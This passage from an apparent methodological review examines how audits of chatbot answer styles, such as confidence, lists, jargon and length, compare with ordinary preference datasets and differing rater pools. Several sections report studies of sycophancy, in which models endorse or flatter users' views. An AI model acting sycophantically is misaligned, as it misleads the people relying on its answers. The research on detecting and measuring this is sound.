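De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalyzed the original choices without recruiting new voters. They fitted a model with all pairwise interactions to those choices, treated it as the truth, and simulated what an experiment with realistic profiles would have found. The intervals in the two lower rows therefore leave out uncertainty about the model itself. When they reweighted the original data directly, the intervals were much wider. For both offices combined, the estimates were −2.87 points for Republican women and +2.84 for Democratic women, and both intervals included zero.

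The reversal also had no single cause. For Democratic congressional candidates, the party label accounted for less than 20% of the gap between the uniform and realistic estimates. Many attributes contributed, though most of their contributions were estimated imprecisely. An auditor who checks only whether citations change the effect of confidence could similarly miss the combined influence of length, formatting, subject and other features.

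The uniform and population versions are the same if the attribute doesn't interact with the others, or if the profiles in the experiment have the same distribution as real ones. For presidential candidates, the two versions were similar for both parties, even though the profiles were just as unrealistic, because gender interacted little with the other attributes.

"No interaction" here means that a cue's effect in percentage points does not depend on the other cues. In the dilution example, confidence always adds 0.8 log-odds, but its average effect is 12 percentage points when the three quality gaps in the table are weighted equally and 9 in a dataset that contains only uneven pairs. An auditor who has ruled out interactions on the log-odds scale therefore still has to weight her pairs realistically to predict win rates.

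De la Cuesta and colleagues offer several designs for doing this in the experiment itself. If a researcher cares about one attribute, she can randomize that attribute with equal probabilities and draw all the others from their real-world distribution. This requires knowing how often attributes occur together, such as long answers and citations. If she knows only how common each attribute is separately, she can still get the right average as long as there are no interactions among three or more attributes. In the gender data, adding some three-way interactions barely changed the estimates.

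An auditor with access to a developer's log has an easier task than a political scientist inventing candidates. If the auditor samples real answers and changes only how confident they sound, the answers' length, citations and formatting already occur in realistic combinations, as far as the edits preserve them. The edited pairs still lack a realistic competitor, but the auditor can have raters compare both the original and edited versions with the other response from the same logged pair.

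## Do effects found in isolation appear in ordinary preference data?

Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness correlated with people's choices in edited pairs, and with the labels on 2,500 pairs from a public dataset for training reward models. The correlations were similar for length, vagueness and sycophancy, but in the edited pairs the correlation was higher for lists and lower for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that raters notice a cue more when little else differs between two responses. But people supplied few of the labels in the public dataset, so regressions on datasets labeled by people are better evidence.

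### Five cues, measured twice

Each cue had 100 edited pairs. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that state an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. The vagueness questions were about research on language technology.

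Three people judged each pair. They could declare a tie and had to explain their choice in writing. Prolific workers judged the pairs for four of the cues, but the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions needed specialist knowledge. Excluding ties and split votes left 85 to 98 pairs for each cue.

Bharadwaj and colleagues plot the correlations without printing them, but most can be worked out approximately. Let $q$ be the share of pairs in which only one response has the cue, and $P$ the share of those pairs in which that response wins. If the responses are in random order, the correlation between the cue and the choice is

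$$r = \sqrt{q}\,(2P - 1)$$

Because $q$ is 1 in edited pairs but lower in the training data, win rates from edited pairs give only an upper limit on the correlation in the training data.

| Cue | Edited pairs: version with the cue wins | Approximate correlation | Training pairs: response with the cue wins | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists | 89.5% | +0.79 | 65.5% | At most +0.31 |
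| Jargon | 20.9% | −0.58 | 54.4% | At most +0.09 |
| Length | 33.7% | −0.33 | Not given | Similar to edited pairs |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | About 0 | Not given | Similar to edited pairs |
| Vagueness | About 26% | About −0.48 | Not given | Similar to edited pairs |

The vagueness figures are the roughest because they are inferred from the reported average of −0.12 and the other four correlations. The length correlation is also uncertain because the researchers counted tokens (words or parts of words) instead of using a yes-or-no cue.

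Correlations are a poor basis for this comparison because, by the formula, a cue's correlation will be low if few pairs differ in it, however much raters care about it. Win rates avoid that problem, and they show that "lower for jargon" understates the difference. People rejected the jargon version in about four out of five edited pairs, but in the training data, responses with jargon won slightly more than half the time.

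### Who chose the winners?

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels in the training data as human preferences. The data come from a collection that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward*. Its first version had 81,973 pairs from four sources:

| Source | Pairs | Share | What decided the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 59,539 | 73% | A reward model scored five responses, and the highest beat the lowest |
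| OffsetBias | 8,504 | 10% | GPT-4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | 9% | People scored the responses, and the more helpful one won |
| WildGuardMix | 6,709 | 8% | A rule under which refusals beat compliance for harmful prompts and lost to it for harmless ones |

Liu and colleagues list the WildGuardMix annotators as human, but a rule determined which response won. They also kept only the pairs that an earlier version of their reward model got right. HelpSteer2 is therefore the only source in which people's opinions of quality decided the winner. Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version of the collection with about 77,000 pairs, so a random sample of 2,500 would include roughly 230 from HelpSteer2.

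The 65.5% for lists and 54.4% for jargon therefore mostly reflect the preferences of other models. The salience explanation concerns what people notice, so it doesn't apply to most of these labels. The source of the labels also weakens another of the study's conclusions. On the edited pairs, the five cues had an average correlation of +0.36 with reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models amplify subtle patterns in human preferences, but the reward models may instead have learned the preferences of the model that labelled most of their training data.

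### Salience and its rivals

The switch from human to model judges could explain most of the difference for jargon. Reward models trained on the Skywork data chose the jargon version in 47.5% of the edited pairs, while people reading the same texts chose it in 20.9%. That increase covers most of the gap to 54.4%. The model that labelled the Magpie pairs was not among those tested, so this evidence is only suggestive.

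Confounding could account for the rest. More than a third of the Skywork pairs are mathematics problems, where a response that uses technical terms may simply be the one that solves the problem. The amount of jargon differs too. One sample edit changes "healthy blood pressure" to "hemodynamic homeostasis", whereas in the training data GPT-4o only judged whether a response contained jargon. Readers may well accept a few technical terms but dislike a text full of them.

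Salience would not explain the jargon result even if people had labelled all the data. If raters dislike jargon but notice it less in natural pairs, its win rate should rise from 20.9% towards 50%, but not above it.

Lists better support the salience explanation, because their effect shrinks but keeps its direction. The change of judge doesn't explain the drop, since people and reward models chose the version with lists about equally often. But other differences in quality could dilute the effect by the same amount. They would have to add up to about 2.9 log-odds, enough to decide 95% of comparisons by themselves. That is a large difference, though most Skywork pairs compare the best of five responses with the worst.

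The instructions could also have inflated the result for lists. They asked the Prolific workers to pay close attention to "the content and formatting of the responses", which would draw attention to lists in any kind of pair. In the study's appendix, the prompt that should remove the lists is a copy of the one that removes sycophancy. This is probably an error in the write-up, because raters would be unlikely to have preferred one version so strongly if both had contained lists.

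Chance is unlikely to explain either difference. The 95% interval is about 82% to 94% for lists, from 95 usable pairs, and 14% to 30% for jargon, from 91. The three apparent matches are less certain because a correlation from about 90 pairs has a margin of error of up to 0.2. There could be a sizeable difference even where the result is described as "largely unchanged".

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

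The votes on Chatbot Arena do come from people. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the group behind the site, used a regression to estimate how much style affects them. The log-odds that model A's answer beats model B's are

$$\log\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the two models' overall strengths, and $z_k$ is the difference between the answers in style feature $k$. Without the strengths, the regression would attribute the success of any good model that happens to write long answers to length. LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values before standardising it, so a 20-token gap counts as small between answers of 520 and 500 tokens but large between answers of 40 and 20.

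The style coefficients $\gamma$ depend on which features are in the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

If the unit is one standard deviation, an answer that is one standard deviation longer beats an otherwise equal one 56% of the time, and an answer with one standard deviation more lists wins less than 51% of the time. Adjusting for these effects still reordered the site's leaderboard. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini fell from sixth to eleventh.

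In the ordinary preference data, lists shift preferences in the same direction as in the edited pairs, but far less. Longer answers do better, as they did in Wu and Aji's audit, whereas people usually rejected the longer version in the edited pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues.

The content of the extra words could explain this pattern. Bharadwaj and colleagues told GPT-4o to lengthen a response and change nothing else, which encourages padding. Wu and Aji's longer answers had room for more information, as do longer answers on Chatbot Arena. LMSYS gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which makes an answer both longer and better. Voters could dislike padding and still choose the longer answer most of the time.

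The coefficient for lists falls by almost three quarters when the regression controls for length. If lists just tend to appear in long answers, the smaller coefficient is closer to the effect of the lists themselves. But if turning prose into a list adds words, controlling for length removes part of the effect that an auditor would want to measure. LMSYS acknowledges that deciding what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. It also calls its analysis observational and says it wants to run randomised trials of length and formatting.

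Arena's later analysis, *Sentiment Control*, added emojis and tone, and used a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time. Arena suggests that some users had asked for abuse, with prompts such as "Roast me". An audit that made answers to gardening questions ruder would probably find that rudeness loses votes, and that finding would be correct for gardening questions even though it differs from Arena's.

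### Seven datasets, several directions

LMSYS chose its style features in advance, whereas Movva and colleagues searched seven datasets for cues that nobody had thought to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that here summarises the difference between two responses using about four active features out of 32. A language model then described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how well the feature predicted the winner, holding the difference in length constant. The features captured about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing.

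Each effect in the table below is the difference between how often response A wins when it has more of the feature and how often it wins when response B has more. This makes the effects about twice as large as the isolated effects in earlier examples, which are measured from 50%. An effect of +19 points here corresponds to a win rate of roughly 60%.

| Feature | Dataset | Effect in points | Direction compared with audits |
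|---|---|---|---|
| Headings, lists and bold type | Chatbot Arena | +19 | Same as for lists in edited pairs |
| Paragraphs instead of bullet points | Community Alignment | −48 | Same as for lists in edited pairs |
| Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | HH-RLHF | −14 | Same as for unsure answers in Hosking and colleagues' audit |
| Definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8 | Same as for assertive answers in that audit |
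| Definitive opinions instead of neutrality | PRISM | −8 | Opposite |

Formatting is the most consistent of these cues, since structured responses did better than plain paragraphs across the datasets. Direct, on-topic answers also did well in every dataset, which fits the finding that raters disliked vagueness in edited pairs.

Confidence is harder to compare. In HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with Anthropic's early assistants, the feature combines sounding unsure with not answering, so a rater who rejects such a response may just want an answer. The PRISM dataset covers people's conversations with 21 models, many of them about values or controversial subjects. Its raters disliked firm opinions, but they also disliked responses that declined to give an opinion (−14 points). Their dislike of a model that takes sides on abortion is weak evidence of how they would react to a missing "probably"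 in advice about tomatoes.

The effects of some cues changed direction between datasets. Flippant jokes won votes on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but lost them in HH-RLHF. Reddit users favoured a critical stance, while raters in Community Alignment, a dataset built to capture differences in values, disfavoured it. Whether an audit of humour matches "ordinary preference data" could therefore depend on which dataset a developer compares it with.

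A preference dataset can only reveal preferences about features that differ between the responses in its pairs, and those differences depend on how developers generate the responses. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from many models and differed in style, tone and willingness to answer. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses expressing diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they mentioned the environment. Evidence about tone is therefore easier to find in PRISM.

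A dataset also provides little evidence about a cue that rarely varies. If only 2% of 10,000 pairs differ in confidence, only those 200 pairs provide direct evidence of its effect, and the margin of error on the win rate is about 7 points. The tomato researcher's isolated effect of 8 points would barely exceed that margin, even before dilution shrank it. A null result from a large dataset may therefore mean only that its pairs seldom differ in the cue.

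Movva and colleagues found that responses in Community Alignment that emphasised sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower, one of the largest effects they found. Raters were apparently rejecting irrelevant material, since the prompts in the examples that Movva and colleagues read had nothing to do with sustainability. The regression alone could be misread as showing hostility to environmentalism, although 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. An audit that added a sustainable option to a question about sustainable travel might find the opposite effect.

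The choice of outcome to predict can matter as much as the dataset. *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports two regressions on PRISM, a dataset in which people scored each response on a 100-point scale. One regression predicted which response in a conversation got the highest score, and the other predicted the scores themselves. By their coefficients, a 10-point rise in the estimated probability that a response was toxic was associated with about 8% higher odds of getting the highest score, but also with a score about 6% lower. Asking follow-up questions showed the same reversal. Both regressions used the same raters and responses, so neither can explain the change of sign.

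### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied the helpfulness data in HH-RLHF. They labelled features of the responses, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's beliefs, and used a regression to predict which response people preferred. With the other features held equal, people were somewhat more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. They were also more likely to prefer truthful responses and, according to Sharma and colleagues' summary, assertive ones.

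The assertiveness result is in the same direction as Hosking and colleagues' audit. The agreement result matches Cheng and colleagues' study, in which participants rated sycophantic replies higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters were evenly split, but with 85 usable pairs, the true share choosing the sycophantic version could be between about 40% and 60%. A small preference for agreement is compatible with all three studies.

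The regression predicted 71.3% of choices correctly in data it had not seen, nearly as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data (about 72%). That suggests the list of features left out little that would help prediction. The regression's accuracy doesn't show that agreement caused any of the choices. A correct response usually agrees with a user who is right. The regression controls for truthfulness, but if the truthfulness labels contain mistakes, some of the effect of truthfulness can look like an effect of agreement.

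*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines validation in ordinary preference data, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Across Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Part of the apparent preference for flattery in ordinary data may therefore be a preference for correct answers. An edited pair in which the user is plainly wrong separates the two, and a developer worried about sycophancy probably cares most about that case.

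### Why the comparison can't settle the matter

Suppose that confidence adds 0.32 log-odds to a response, as in the tomato audit, and that a specific detail adds 1. Suppose also that confident answers in a developer's data contain such a detail 40 percentage points more often than hedged ones do. A regression that leaves out detail would then report approximately

$$0.32 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.72$$

At equal quality, that corresponds to a win rate of 67% instead of 58%. If the hedged answers were instead more detailed by the same margin, the regression coefficient would be −0.08, and confidence would appear to lower the win rate slightly. The raters value confidence equally in both cases, so the audit would correctly measure 0.32 in each.

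A developer could add detail as a variable in the regression, but only after thinking of it and finding a way to measure it. The main advantage of randomised editing is that the researcher doesn't need to know what usually accompanies confidence, but the edited pairs are artificial and may contain off-target changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues built their edited pairs because simple correlations can mix up several features, and that objection applies equally to the correlations they report in the training data.

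An audit and a regression can disagree because of confounding, dilution, interactions between cues, different raters or different prompts. The disagreement is a single number, so it can't show how much each of these contributed. Confounding alone may be enough to cause a disagreement, since Reber and colleagues' naive estimates for length were much larger than RATE's even when the same reward models judged the responses.

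Agreement between the audit and the regression is reassuring only if they are unlikely to share an error. If GPT-4o adds a concrete detail whenever asked to sound more confident, and naturally confident answers also contain more details, both methods will overstate the effect of confidence.

Hosking and colleagues used the same models, tasks and rater pool for both methods, which makes the two unusually easy to compare. Raters marked fewer errors in more assertive answers, both when hidden instructions varied the assertiveness and when the researchers measured how assertive the answers sounded, with or without such an instruction. Because the link also appears in the measurements, it is less likely to come from strange answers produced by the instruction to sound unsure. The manipulation, in turn, makes it less likely that raters merely heard good answers as assertive.

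Different people marked assertiveness and errors, so one rater's mood can't explain the link, but a general impression of quality could still have influenced both groups. When Hosking and colleagues showed raters a response written for a different prompt, the raters marked more factual errors in it, although a mismatched prompt doesn't make a statement false. An answer that seems good overall may likewise get higher marks for assertiveness and fewer for errors.

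## Would a different pool of raters respond the same way?

Hosking and colleagues drew all their raters from the same online panel, so a difference between pools could not distort the comparison of manipulated and measured assertiveness. Such a difference could mislead a developer who relies on someone else's audit, because the audit's raters are usually crowdworkers, while the developer's may be trained contractors, specialists or the chatbot's own users.

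### Who the raters are

Researchers mostly screen crowdworkers for reliability and fluency. Wu and Aji accepted only Americans on Mechanical Turk who had completed over 5,000 assignments with a success rate of at least 99%. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), which studied AI-assisted labelling, recruited Prolific members in the US or UK who had English as a first language, some college education and an approval rating of 95% or more. Neither set of rules requires knowledge of the texts' subjects.

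AI companies keep much of their preference data private, but the public datasets show how much rater pools vary. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) hired raters in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India through a data-labelling platform for Community Alignment, the dataset described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They trained the raters and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. PRISM also covers many countries, but *PLURAL* (2026) criticises it for leaning heavily towards Western ones.

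The amount of work each person does also differs. These averages come from dividing the comparisons by the raters:

| Source | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji's crowdworkers | 377 | 5,280 | 14 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |

A few raters with unusual tastes could noticeably affect the HH-RLHF data, and those whoworked on it had far more time to form habits than raters in a typical audit.

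Public arenas rely on volunteers, who bring their own questions. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) reports that bold type and a varied vocabulary were the features most consistently associated with winning votes on Compar:IA, an arena backed by the French government. On Chatbot Arena, length mattered much more than bold type. The two sites differ in their voters, their languages and probably their questions, so this contrast can't be attributed to the voters alone.

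### Different tastes and different cue effects

An audit's result carries over to a second pool of raters if the cue has the same effect there, even if the two pools give different scores. Suppose crowdworkers give the confident tomato answer 4.2 out of 5 and the hedged one 4.0, while contractors give them 3.2 and 3.0. The contractors score both answers lower, but confidence adds 0.2 in both pools. The result would not carry over if, for example, confidence added nothing for the contractors.

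Much of the evidence on rater demographics concerns overall preferences. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 Prolific members in the US and UK talked to two anonymous models at once and picked the better one. On average, a model's rank among the 28 tested differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. One Mistral model came second among British participants aged 18 to 34 and tenth among those over 55.

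This does not show that older people respond differently to confidence or any other cue. The models differ in many ways. Participants also chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have judged different kinds of conversation.

Studies have linked familiarity with AI both to how much people trust it overall and to how much new information changes that trust. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (2025), students who frequently used ChatGPT trusted it more than those who rarely did, while students who understood how language models work trusted it less. If these differences apply equally to every answer, they don't change the gap in trust between a confident answer and a hedged one. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) is more relevant to audits because it measured the effect of adding information about the risks of using AI for health questions. The information lowered trust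 more among people who knew less about AI.

Careless raters can make two pools appear to respond differently to cues. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people interpret "they", had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. Random clicking weakens the effects of all cues together, so a careless pool will seem less sensitive to every cue. If one cue's effect reverses between pools, or shrinks while another's stays the same, the pools probably do respond differently.

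### Experts and crowdworkers on the same texts

In Wu and Aji's study, the experts cared about length roughly as much as the crowdworkers did, but penalised major factual errors far more. An audit using these crowdworkers would therefore have predicted the experts' response to length well but badly underestimated their response to factual errors. Grammatical mistakes lowered an answer's score by 76 Elo points with crowdworkers and 54 with experts, but some kinds of answer appeared in only 28 of the experts' comparisons, so a difference that small is weak evidence that the two groups differ.

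In a study of literary writing, readers trained in creative writing and general readers had opposite preferences. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked trained writers and three AI models for passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The judges were 28 people with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated Prolific members, and none of them knew who had written each passage. Judging by the reported odds ratios, the trained readers chose the AI passage as better written roughly 27% of the time and the general readers roughly 57%.

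The general readers hardly agreed with one another, but they don't seem to have been guessing, since guessing would have produced 50%. The trained readers had also written the human passages. They never judged their own, but they may have favoured writing from people with the same training.

Chakrabarty and colleagues connect the split to the mannerisms of AI prose. Among trained readers, passages that detection software scored as more likely to be AI-written did much worse on quality, with a coefficient of −2.01 log-odds. Among general readers the coefficient works out at +0.60. But the software flagged 97% of the AI passages and none of the human ones, so its score is almost the same variable as whether AI wrote the passage. The coefficients also convert to the odds ratios from the plain comparison of human and AI writing ($e^{-2.01} = 0.13$ and $e^{0.60} = 1.82$). They confirm that the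 groups differ but don't show which features of AI prose the trained readers disliked. A separate analysis attributed about 16% of the effect to measurable features of style, particularly clichés.

The gap between the pools also depended on the AI. After the researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT on an author's complete works, trained readers chose its passages 58% of the time and general readers 70%. The gap shrank from about 30 percentage points to 12, and both groups preferred the AI's passages. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same pattern. So if two pools disagree about one model's responses, a developer can't assume they will disagree about the next model's.

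Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, trained a separate statistical model to predict each of 101 readers' preferences from 17 features of the stories, then grouped the readers by the features their models relied on. One group, mostly non-experts, gave more weight to readability and rich vocabulary, while the other, mostly experts, gave more weight to the development of themes and emotions. Some of this difference may come from the stories themselves, because the data came from five earlier studies and the critics did not read the same stories as the students and crowdworkers. The method also measures how much a feature helps predict a reader's preferences, not whether the reader likes that feature.

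### Raters who can't see the problem

Experts may respond differently because they notice things that other raters miss. *What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts from people venting or asking for advice, with no special instructions, as a close friend, or as a therapist. The friend version more often endorsed the poster's view of events or judgment of other people, so the study resembles an audit of sycophancy.

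Two clinically trained annotators marked where the endorsement occurred, though they agreed with each other only moderately. A majority of the ordinary raters spotted 18 of the 30 instances that both clinicians had marked (60%, 95% interval 42% to 75%). The ordinary raters also rated the friend and therapist versions as about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4). The clinicians did not rate helpfulness, so it is unknown whether noticing the endorsement would have changed their preference.

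*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026) provides similar evidence from advice for victims of such abuse, which includes stalking through a phone. Participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers that experts considered flawed. Experts considered only 22 answers perfect, so the study could have missed a small difference.

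None of these experiments varied how confident an answer sounded. A rater who knows why tomato leaves turn yellow probably relies less on tone, because she can judge the claim itself, and she may even penalise confidence she knows is unjustified. If so, an audit using crowdworkers would overstate the effect of a confident tone on specialists.

### Background, values and language

Kyrychenko and colleagues tested whether the effects of seven features on PRISM scores depended on a rater's age, gender, ethnicity, or belief that AI should reflect their values. Of the 28 possible differences, five met their strict standard of evidence. The table converts their coefficients to show how much more or less a response's score changes in the first group than in the second when the estimated probability that it has the feature rises by 10 percentage points.

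| Feature | Groups compared | Difference in effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | White and non-white raters | +3% |
| Reasoning and nuance | Raters who want AI to reflect their values and those who care less | −3% |
| Curiosity | The same two groups | +2% |
| Personal stories | Under 45 and over 45 | −3% |
| Toxicity | Under 45 and over 45 | −8% |

Across all raters, the same rise in reasoning and nuance went with a score about 13% higher, so differences of 3% change the size of that effect but not its direction. The difference for toxicity is larger than the overall effect of about −6%, so an audit of rudeness could easily go wrong if its raters were much younger than the developer's. For expressions of compassion, respect and shared interests, the researchers found no clear differences between groups. But the PRISM raters wrote their own prompts, so apparent differences between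 groups could partly reflect what they asked about.

Most other large datasets provide less evidence about cues. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the five Community Alignment countries, who chose among responses written to express different values, such as religious tradition or individual autonomy. Preferences varied widely within every country, which suggests that nationality is a crude way to classify raters. But preferences about values may not predict how people react to tone or formatting. DICES, in which several people rate each conversation, focuses on safety. Preferences can also be reversed between datasets, as with the jokes that won votes on Reddit and lost them in HH-RLHF, but the prompts and responses differ too, so the raters may not be the reason.

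In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested the same people in two languages to isolate the effect of language. They recruited three groups of 45 bilinguals, who spoke English and either French, German or Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and the opening of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and decided whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. When the opening expressed strong certainty, participants relied on the AI 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

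Participants relied more on both confident and hedged answers in Japanese than in English, so the Japanese figure for confident answers doesn't by itself show that confidence works better in Japanese. If reliance rose equally for both, replacing a hedge with a confident phrase would have the same effect in either language. Rathi and colleagues conclude that hedges do less to discourage reliance in Japanese, where speakers use them routinely. An auditor would need to measure the gap in preference between confident and hedged answers in each language, since these participants never chose between two answers.

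### Raters who ask an AI

Some raters may not be supplying their own judgments. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed AI-written answers. The true number affected is probably higher, because researchers with more than five years' experience reported it more often (60%). Earlier studies cited in the paper estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and that 34% of Prolific participants admit using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey itself.

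These figures are for writing tasks. A rater who only has to click on the better answer has less reason to use AI, but pasting two long answers into a chatbot is quicker than reading them. This use of AI is also harder to catch, because the researchers who had noticed AI use relied mostly on writing style and suspiciously fast work, and a click leaves no writing to examine.

The effect on an audit could be substantial. Wu and Aji also used GPT-4 as a judge, and their ratings imply that it would choose a correct answer over an equally long one with major errors about 97% of the time, compared with 59% for the crowdworkers. If GPT-4 had secretly supplied 30% of the crowdworkers' judgments, the result would have been

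$$0.7 \times 59\% + 0.3 \times 97\% \approx 70\%$$

The crowdworkers would have looked like much better fact-checkers than they were. They would also have seemed to prefer longer answers more strongly, choosing the longer of two correct answers 74% of the time instead of 67%. If the developer's raters use the same AI equally often, the audit could still predict their choices correctly, but neither dataset would measure human preferences alone.

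### Reweighting the audit

If raters of different types respond differently to a cue, an auditor can estimate the effect within each type and average the results using the target pool's shares:

$$\tau_{\text{target}} = \sum_t \pi_t \, \tau_t$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the isolated effect among raters of type $t$, and $\pi_t$ is the share of the target pool's comparisons that such raters make. The share of comparisons matters more than the share of people because one rater may judge a hundred times as many pairs as another.

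Suppose the tomato researcher asked her raters whether they garden. Of her 1,000 judgments, 900 came from people who don't and 100 from people who do:

| Raters | Judgments | Chose the confident answer | Isolated effect | Share of developer's comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-gardeners | 900 | 59% | +9 points | 40% |
| Gardeners | 100 | 49% | −1 point | 60% |

Her overall result is 58%, the same 8 points as before. For the developer's pool, the estimate is $0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 3$ points.

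That estimate is imprecise because most of the weight now falls on the 100 gardeners' judgments. If all the judgments are independent, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 3.1 for the original result. The researcher would have done better to recruit gardeners in the developer's proportions from the start.

Reweighting also works only if she measured the characteristics that matter. If she had recorded age instead of gardening experience, and gardeners were equally common at every age in her audit, she would have found 8 points in every age group, so reweighting by age would not have brought her closer to 3.

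Petrova and colleagues reweighted their model rankings by age, ethnicity and politics to match census data. This corrects for having too many young participants, but not for any differences between a 60-year-old who does paid studies on Prolific and one who doesn't. And an auditor needs to match the people who rated a particular dataset, not the census.

Finally, every type in the target pool must appear in the audit. If the researcher had no gardeners, she would know only that non-gardeners contribute 3.6 points to the developer's total. The gardeners' effect could in principle be anywhere from −50 to +50 points, so the total could range from about −26 to +34. She could use a statistical model to extrapolate from the raters she has, but she would then be assuming the answer to her own question.

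The same problem arises whenever a developer uses trained specialists and the audit used only crowdworkers. Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers were all college-educated, and reweighting them by age or schooling would probably not have revealed that trained writers had the opposite preference. A sample of 28 trained writers was enough to show this, so even a small group of specialists can be more useful to an audit than hundreds more crowdworkers.

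## How much do the results depend on what raters are asked to do?

Even a developer's own raters may respond to a cue differently in an audit than in their usual work, because the task has changed. In the audit, they may have to score answers one at a time instead of choosing between two, or explain each choice.

Like a different rater pool, a new task affects the result if it changes the gap between the scores for the confident and hedged answers, rather than just raising or lowering both. Most experiments on task design measure how far raters' responses move overall, so they are indirect evidence about cues.

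### What researchers told the raters

Published instructions vary a good deal. The table below includes one study that was not an audit. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) compared ways of collecting feedback by having people judge ordinary pairs of responses.

| Raters | Task | What the instructions emphasised | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosking and colleagues, quality group | Score two answers from 1 to 5 | "whatever criteria you think are important" | £0.30 per pair |
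| Hosking and colleagues, error group | Mark seven kinds of error in two answers, then score both | The list of errors, and checking facts online | £0.60 per pair |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Choose an answer or a tie, and explain why | "the content and formatting of the responses" | $1.00 per pair |
| Bansal and colleagues, ranking group | Choose an answer or "equal" | Accuracy, coherence, harmlessness and the rater's own judgement | $18 an hour |

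The instructions to raters mentioned formatting, which may have inflated the preference for lists that Bharadwaj and colleagues found. All four of their Prolific studies used the same wording, so the data can't show by how much. Giving a random half of the raters instructions without the word "formatting" would have measured the effect.

Instructions for collecting real preference data can be more specific about what to penalise. In 2022, OpenAI published its instructions to the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. It told them to favour helpful, truthful and harmless answers, and to treat overly long or rambling answers as less helpful. A rater following these instructions might reject a padded answer that a rater free to use any criteria would accept.

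Raters' beliefs about the AI can also affect their preferences. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), people compared videos of a simulated self-driving car. The researchers primed some participants to change their beliefs about what the car could do, and this changed which videos they preferred. Telling raters in an audit that a chatbot is an early prototype might similarly make them more suspicious of a confident tone, though driving videos are weak evidence for that.

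### Small changes in wording

Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, varied the instructions people received for rating how offensive a text was and for choosing the emotion it expressed. They compared a basic instruction with nine variants for each task. Ten Prolific members labelled each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of the same task.

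| Change to the instructions | Offensiveness labels | Emotion labels |
|---|---|---|
| Different answer options | Changed | Changed |
| Options in a different order | Changed | No clear change |
| Added definitions | Changed | No clear change |
| Request for a confidence score | Changed | No clear change |
| "Be careful with your answer" | No clear change | Changed |
| Misspelled options | No clear change | Changed |
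| Capitalised options | No clear change | No clear change |
| A different conjunction | No clear change | No clear change |
| Request for an explanation | Not tested | No clear change |

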